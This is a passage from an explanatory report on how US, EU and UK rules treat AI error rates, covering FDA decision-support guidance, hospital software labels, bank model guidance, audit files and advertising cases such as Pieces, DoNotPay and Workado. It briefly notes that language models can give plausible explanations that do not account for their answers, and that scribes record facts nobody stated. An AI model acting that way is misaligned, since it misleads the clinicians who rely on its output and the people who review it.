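The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is likely to escape regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. Software that gives time-critical instructions or hides its logic is more likely to be regulated.

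In its revised January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA says it will not enforce device rules against tools that give a single recommendation if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

A tool that suggests a child's meropenem dose to a hospital pharmacist has a good chance of falling outside the device rules if it shows the child's weight, the reference range and the calculation. If it shows only the dose, it is probably a device. Language models make this condition difficult to apply because they can write a plausible explanation that does not account for the answer. For example, a pharmacist who reviewed only Claude's dialysis calculation in the dosing study would have found nothing wrong.

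An AI scribe that only drafts notes usually isn't a medical device, so it can reach clinics without any federal review of how often it records the wrong drug. Diagnostic tools for patients face stricter rules because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because the FDA looks at what its maker intends it to do. Advertising can be evidence of that intent, so a company that promotes its chatbot for managing symptoms weakens its argument that it isn't a medical product.

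#### What goes into the submission and the label

Most makers of moderate-risk devices have to show that their product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Makers of new kinds of devices or the highest-risk devices face more demanding procedures, and many low-risk devices need no submission.

An AI device submission normally reports how closely the output matches a reference standard, such as the judgment of expert radiologists. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended reporting confidence intervals and separate results for relevant patient groups, and summarising performance in the labelling. There is no general pass mark. For software that drafts radiology reports, the rate of invented findings would be an obvious measure to include, but the maker and the FDA would have to agree on it for that product.

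The FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026 (JD Supra, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*). The withdrawal removed recommendations, but makers must still meet the statutory standard for their type of device.

A change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, unless the FDA has approved a plan for that change in advance. If a device maker rents its language model and the supplier replaces the model without notice, the maker may be selling a device that the FDA never cleared. The maker therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or gives it time to test the next one.

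### The label that American hospitals are about to lose

Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they offer. A hospital using a sepsis alert, for example, could find out who funded it, which patients' data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

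The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised its removal in October. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, presents the change as a way to reduce burdens on developers and encourage innovation. The office had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but dropped 14 and revised seven (Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still removed the label. Developers also no longer have to manage the tools' risks or keep the disclosures up to date as a condition of certification, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

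*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on AI in healthcare, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels, compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already dealt with safety and discrimination. Most commenters opposed the proposal. Some replied that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside.

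The objection is persuasive. A purchasing committee needs validation results before it signs a contract, even if no doctor ever looks at them. FDA regulation doesn't ensure that the committee gets them, because many decision-support tools are not devices. A tool can fall outside device regulation because clinicians are able to review its recommendations, yet its developer no longer has to publish the information that would help them do so.

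From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them again with every model update. A hospital buying a generative tool should add the unsupported-claim rate and the omission rate, because the 31 attributes include neither.

### Banks after SR 11-7

For 15 years the main American guidance on testing banks' models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. It was not legally binding, but examiners expected banks to follow it and criticised those that didn't. Validation had three parts, which are easiest to see in a model that predicts whether borrowers will default:

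- **Conceptual soundness.** The bank examined the model's design, assumptions and data, for example whether payment history was a sensible predictor for new immigrants who had none.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** It checked that the model still worked as intended when customers, products or markets changed, and compared it with alternatives.
- **Outcomes analysis.** It compared predictions with results. If the model predicted that 5% of a group would default and 9% did, the bank had to find out why.

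People independent of the model's developers were to do this work, and the bank was to review each model at least once a year. These expectations also applied to models bought from vendors.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but gives banks more freedom to decide how much testing each model needs. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

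The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The same wording appears in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

The exclusion may change less than it seems. SR 11-7 defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, so it was already doubtful that a chatbot, which produces text, qualified. Many banks applied the guidance to chatbots anyway. Outcomes analysis would have suited chatbots well, since comparing the fees a chatbot quotes with the current fee schedule amounts to measuring its unsupported-claim rate.

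Some generative AI can still come under SR 26-2 indirectly. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model and treats input quality as part of that model's risk. If the language model misstates income in 3% of applications, the people validating the credit model need to know that error rate.

#### What still binds the banks

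Under the footnote, banks should use their existing risk management and governance to choose controls for tools the guidance does not cover. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same point in its title. The advice is good, but it doesn't specify how many conversations a bank should test or what error rate it should accept.

Other duties are more definite. Federal law requires banks to operate safely and soundly, with adequate internal controls. A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If an AI-written letter cites a missed payment that is not in the applicant's file, the lender has broken that rule, even if it was right to refuse the loan. Consumer protection law also applies to chatbots, as the previous section explained. These rules all give banks a reason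 to measure error rates, though none requires banks to file them.

In April 2026 the regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by early December. A request for information only collects comments, so new guidance is probably further off.

The British rules are wider. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, define a model's output as quantitative or qualitative, which could include a chatbot's answer.

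A bank listed on a US stock exchange also files annual reports with the SEC. No SEC rule requires these reports to include an AI error rate, but the bank must disclose material risks and may not describe a known problem as a mere possibility. If a chatbot's errors had already cost the bank $200 million in refunds, a warning that AI "could" make mistakes would probably mislead investors.

### What to put in an audit file

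An **audit file** holds the tests, logs, limits and decisions that let an outsider check how a company controlled its system. The table shows which parts are required for the two kinds of system with the strictest rules. The EU column describes the duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

| Item | What to record | EU high-risk system | US medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Users, tasks and forbidden uses | Required | Required |
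| Sources | The documents that count as support, with their dates | Training and test data required; list of retrieved documents prudent | Description of test data expected; the rest prudent |
| Test design | How the tester drew the sample, and who labelled it | Required | Required if a submission relies on the test |
| Rates with intervals | Unsupported claims, omissions and refusals, each with its denominator | Accuracy required; the rest prudent | Performance results required in most submissions; intervals expected |
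| Severity | A scale fixed in advance, and the number of errors at each grade | Risk assessment required; graded counts prudent | Risk assessment required; graded counts prudent |
| Known failures | Examples, and the conditions that produce them | Required | Required if they affect safe use |
| Review rules | Which outputs a person checks, and how many errors reviewers catch | Oversight measures required; catch rate prudent | Prudent, unless safety depends on the review |
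| Logs | Questions, answers, retrieved documents and model version | Event logs required; full text prudent | Complaint records required; full logs prudent |
| Model changes | Version, date, reason and new test results | Required | Required |
| Corrections | Who reported the error, what changed and whom the company told | Required for serious incidents and systems that break the rules | Required for complaints and for fixes that reduce a health risk |

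For law firms' research tools, bank chatbots and ordinary medical scribes, nearly everything in the table is prudent but not legally required. The exceptions come from rules that govern the business rather than the technology. Brokers, for example, must keep records of their communications with customers, and FINRA suggests logging prompts and outputs too.

The EU duties in the table fall mainly on developers. A hospital or bank that deploys a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs, but it doesn't have to measure the error rate itself. It should usually measure it anyway, because the developer will not have tested the system on that hospital's patients or that bank's products.

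#### An example for a hospital scribe

Suppose a hospital tests an AI scribe on 400 randomly chosen consultations. Experts find an unsupported claim in 32 notes, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 11.1%. Four notes, or 1%, contain a major one, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.5%. Before the test, the hospital decided to launch the scribe only if the whole interval for major errors was below 3%. The file should give the date of that decision. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the hospital chose the limit after seeing the result.

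The file should then describe the four major errors. In three of them, the scribe wrote "no known allergies", although nobody had mentioned allergies. The hospital configures the software to leave that field blank unless the recording contains an answer, and tests it again. The second test needs new consultations, because a fix can work on the notes that revealed the problem and fail on others.

The file should also show how often reviewers change the output. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether treatments qualify for payment. Nonalgorithmic reports figures for Texas from records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. This isn't an error rate, since the software may have been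 right to send doubtful requests to a person. A file that recorded only the final decisions would not show how many approvals came from reviewers.

Logs are the records companies are most likely to delete too soon. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep them for at least six months, but claimants under the new Product Liability Directive normally have three years from discovering the damage to sue. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months would have followed the Act but might be unable to defend itself. Privacy law limits how long the hospital can keep recordings of patients, so it could keep the full recordings for a short time and the model version, test results and corrections for much longer.

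### Whether a candid file helps the other side

A lawyer might advise a company not to record its system's error rates. A file that lists known failures helps a claimant prove that the harm was foreseeable, and juries can react badly to a company that knew of a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but the company had not made cheap changes that would have protected it.

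The worry is reasonable, but Ford's main problem was that it sold the car without fixing the tank. A record of a danger and then of its repair is some of the best evidence of reasonable care a company can have. Failing to test can itself be negligent, and a company without a file would have to defend its system from memory. Its employees' emails would probably reveal the known failures anyway, in less careful language.

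A company cannot lawfully omit the required information for a regulated system. In the EU, giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine, and withholding documents in a product liability case can trigger the presumption of defect described earlier.

Some legal protections exist, but they are narrow:

- American attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so sending test results to a lawyer does not hide them.
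- Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Courts often refuse to extend it to the investigation that led to the repair.
- American hospitals can protect some analysis of errors by reporting it to a patient safety organisation under a 2005 federal law. Records that a hospital must keep for other reasons are not protected.
- A bank that gives privileged documents to its federal regulator does not lose the privilege against other people.
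- The AI Office may use information it collects under its new investigation powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. That does not prevent a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

A company can also reduce the risk by wording the file carefully. An entry such as "The scribe makes up allergies and we're going to get sued" is damaging if a claimant quotes it and is of little use to an engineer. A better entry would be "In 3 of 400 notes, the scribe recorded 'no known allergies' when nobody had discussed allergies. We disabled automatic completion of that field on 12 March." This discloses the same fault, and adds how often it occurred and what the company did about it.

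The most dangerous entry in the file is a known failure that nobody has acted on. Every known failure should have a named person responsible, a deadline and a decision. The company may accept a small risk, but it should record the reason at the time. If it cannot give a reason it would be willing to defend to an injured patient, it should fix the problem or switch the feature off.

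## Backing up an accuracy figure given to customers

Few of the rules in the previous section require a company to publish an error rate, but a company that advertises one must be able to support it with evidence, which American lawyers call **substantiation**. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has held since 1972 that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Like a chatbot's answer, an advertised accuracy figure can be true but unsupported, and the company has still broken the law if it had no good evidence for the figure when it made the claim.

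How much evidence the FTC expects depends on the product, the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do and what experts would consider reasonable. An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, must have at least that proof.

Other countries have similar rules. The UK's advertising code requires companies to have documentary evidence before an ad appears, and EU law lets courts and authorities order an advertiser to produce its evidence. China's Advertising Law requires more disclosure. An ad that uses data must name the source and state any limits on when and where the data apply.

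### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

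The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024, alleging that the company had made deceptive claims about accuracy. His office said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". Neither side's public statements included test results, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

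The agreement is an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a kind of settlement under the state's consumer protection law, and no court ruled on the dispute. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

Pieces agreed that whenever it advertises a metric for its generative AI, it will either define the metric and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or how it tests them. It must also tell customers about limitations it knows of or reasonably could know of, including the risk that a wrong output will injure a patient.

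The whole agreement lasts five years, including the ban on misrepresentation, which WilmerHale describes as permanent. According to Pieces, the attorney general can end the agreement after one year on request. Deceptive advertising will still be illegal in Texas after the agreement ends, but Pieces will no longer have a specific duty to explain its metrics.

### What it would take to support one in 100,000

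By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe errors to support its figure at 95% confidence. If reviewers found one severe error, Pieces would need about 474,000 reviewed summaries with no others.

Pieces had plenty of summaries, more than 5.4 million by September 2024, but reviewing them is difficult. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a 2024 study in which a clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-written summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 255 years of full-time work. Even a five-minute check of each would take 25,000 hours. If the reviewers caught only two-thirds of severe errors, they would have to read 450,000 summaries.

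A company might rely on its customers' corrections instead. In an announcement by Pieces Technologies (2023), a hospital's chief medical officer praised the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries. A low percentage could mean that the summaries contained few errors or that busy doctors didn't notice them. In Biro's experiment, described earlier, doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

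The same announcement gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or one in 1,000. In its opening summary, this appeared as "<.001", without a percent sign. Adding a percent sign to that number produces the later figure of one in 100,000. There is no evidence that Pieces made this mistake, and the company said at the time that its error rate was improving rapidly. But a hospital that saw both figures had good reason to ask for the test behind the later one. Over 5.4 million summaries, the earlier rate would allow up to 5,400 severe errors and the later one up to 54.

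### What counts as severe, and when the company counts

Reiter (2025) argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that reducing damaging errors matters much more than reducing the total number of errors. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are serious. This is a good reason for a company to report severe errors separately, provided it explains what it counts as severe.

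Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 summaries written by a company's software contain an unsupported claim. In 440 of them, the claim could change a patient's treatment if nobody noticed it, and in one it injures a patient. Depending on how it defines an error, the company could advertise an error rate of 1%, 0.44% or one in 100,000. The last figure would be especially unreliable, because the company would learn only of injuries that somebody traced back to its software.

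In Asgari's study of clinical notes, 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, ten of the 19 hallucinations could have done so. If a vendor reports a rate of severe hallucinations thousands of times lower than its overall hallucination rate, it is probably using a much narrower definition of severity.

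The overall rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) had an AI judge assess notes from 100 consultations. The judge reported an average hallucination rate of 35.2% when it had to take the transcript literally, but 9.1% when it could accept sound clinical inferences. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%. A vendor has to choose a definition and can publish it. Abridge, which also sells software for clinical notes, has published guidelines for grading how well the transcript supports each claim and how serious any unsupported claim is.

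The stage at which the company counts errors matters just as much. Pieces said in 2023 that it achieved its low error rate with "adversarial AI" and human supervision. Suppose a system writes 100,000 drafts and 100 contain a severe error. An automatic check removes 90 of the errors, and human reviewers remove nine of the remaining ten. The severe error rate is one in 1,000 for drafts and one in 100,000 for released summaries. Both rates are accurate, and the second is more relevant to a doctor reading the finished summary. But it measures the software and the reviewers together, so a hospital that bought the software without the reviewers would get ten times as many severe errors.

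The details behind an accuracy figure can affect contract claims as well as advertising. Pieces guaranteed its hallucination rate in its contracts with customers. A hospital relying on such a guarantee needs the contract to define a "severe" hallucination, or it may be unable to prove that the vendor broke its promise.

### What DoNotPay and Workado had tested

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" demand letters tailored to each case. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* alleges that a customer who wanted to sue for assault had to supply only a short phrase about the incident, which the service turned into a half-page letter. The company had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and had not employed or retained lawyers to check their accuracy. Its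 website also displayed a quotation that looked like praise from the *Los Angeles Times* but came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence. This means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively with methods their profession accepts. The company must also keep any tests and complaints that cast doubt on its claims. It paid $193,000 under the order without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC told commenters on the settlement that the order covers performance claims about any professional service, so the company could not switch to advertising an untested "robot accountant".

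Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

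The FTC confused those last two figures in its press release, which gave 53% as the tool's accuracy. Accuracy covers both AI-written and human-written texts, while 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the tool caught. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of each, the tool would have correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts as human. That 96% would matter most to a student worried about a false accusation, while a marketer trying to catch AI-written copy would care most about the 53.2%.

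The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, required no payment from Workado but is stricter than the DoNotPay order about old evidence. Workado needs recent enough evidence each time it repeats a claim, so it could not safely keep advertising a model's test result after replacing that model. It must keep the test data, its reasons for choosing the metric, and an explanation of why the data suit the tool's expected uses. It must also record how it excluded training data from the test, because a model can score well on texts it was trained on.

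### The SEC's cases

The SEC has brought similar cases, though most concern whether a company used AI as it said, rather than how often the AI was wrong. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 for falsely telling clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments. Another adviser, Global Predictions, agreed to pay $175,000, partly for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

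The SEC's case against Presto Automation, settled in January 2025, involved something closer to an accuracy claim. Presto said its system for taking drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-takers. In fact, people had to help with the vast majority of orders. As with the hypothetical clinical summaries above, customers might have received the right result, but the company credited the software with work people had done. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and weak finances.

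| Company | What it claimed | What the evidence was | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 | Not public | None |
| DoNotPay | Performance like a human lawyer's | No test of that claim | $193,000 |
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy on many kinds of text | A test on academic text | None |
| Delphia | AI that used clients' data to invest | It had not used the data | $225,000 |
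| Presto | Orders without human order-takers | People helped with most orders | None |

All five companies settled, so none of these cases produced a court ruling on how much testing an AI accuracy claim needs. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for evidence supporting such claims are still developing.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

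The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and possible harm to consumers. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

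The investigation had apparently not led to any charges by early December, and none of the reporting on it concerns published hallucination rates. The FTC could still examine those rates, since its authority over deceptive claims covers a developer's error rates as well as accuracy claims like Workado's 98.3%. For now, the DoNotPay and Workado cases are better guides to what the FTC expects.

### Do these cases encourage honest figures or silence?

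A cautious lawyer might advise a company not to publish an accuracy figure. The attorney general investigated Pieces over a figure it had published, and had no figure to dispute from a competitor that published none. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to independent testing, and one of them also wanted it to publish the results. The FTC declined because it thought it enough to require evidence for any claims Workado chose to make. Workado can therefore comply by making no claims about how well its tool works.

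But leaving out accuracy figures protects a company only if it also avoids vaguer claims that it has no evidence for. DoNotPay never advertised an error rate, and the FTC still treated "robot lawyer" as a claim about performance. The attorney general's complaint about Pieces also cited the company's description of its products as "highly accurate".

The penalties may also be too small to deter exaggeration. DoNotPay's $193,000 payment equals a year's fees from about 900 subscribers. Both FTC orders also require the company to email customers about the settlement. These emails may hurt its reputation more than the payment does, but the company sends them only after the claim has attracted those customers.

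These cases discourage companies from inventing precise figures more than from publishing honest measurements. Regulators objected to figures that lacked adequate evidence or relied on evidence from the wrong task, and none of the cases involved a company that had published a modest error rate and explained it properly. But the cases give a company little reason to publish such a rate when its competitors publish nothing. Large customers are better placed to create that incentive. If hospitals refused to buy an AI scribe without a documented error rate, a vendor with a well-tested rate of 1% would have an advantage over one that only described its product as "accurate".

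### A checklist for published figures

An accuracy figure can be backed up in a few sentences, as a published study of an AI adviser for African primary care clinics shows. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). It defines hallucinations as "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information" and notes that the evaluators' comments on 20 of the 50 were too vague to show what had gone wrong.

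The checklist below works for a company writing an accuracy figure and for a customer reading one. The examples use the hypothetical hospital scribe from the previous section, with some details added.

| Item | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Did the test use the same kind of work, users and sources as the customer will? | Notes of adult outpatient consultations in English, checked against the recordings |
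| Denominator | Is this a share of claims, sentences or whole documents, and does it include refusals? | 4 of 400 notes; the scribe produced a note every time |
| Severity | Which errors count, and did the tester define them before the test? | Unsupported claims that could change diagnosis or treatment, defined in advance |
| Sample | How did the tester choose the cases, and how wide is the interval? | Random consultations; 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.5% |
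| Reviewer | Who looked for errors, how many did they miss, and had anyone already corrected the output? | Two doctors working separately on unedited drafts; they caught 18 of 20 planted errors |
| Date | When did the test take place, and have the sources or users changed since? | February 2026; no change in clinics or note templates |
| Model version | Does the customer get the version that the tester used? | Version 3.2; the vendor will repeat the test before any replacement |

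An advertisement has little room for all this, but it can give the main figure with its denominator and definition and link to the rest. The link doesn't make a misleading headline acceptable. If the scribe makes major errors in 1% of notes and unsupported claims in 8%, "99% accurate" would mislead a doctor who took it to mean that 99% of notes contained no errors. "Major errors in 1% of notes, and unsupported claims in 8%" is short enough for an advertisement and much harder to misunderstand.
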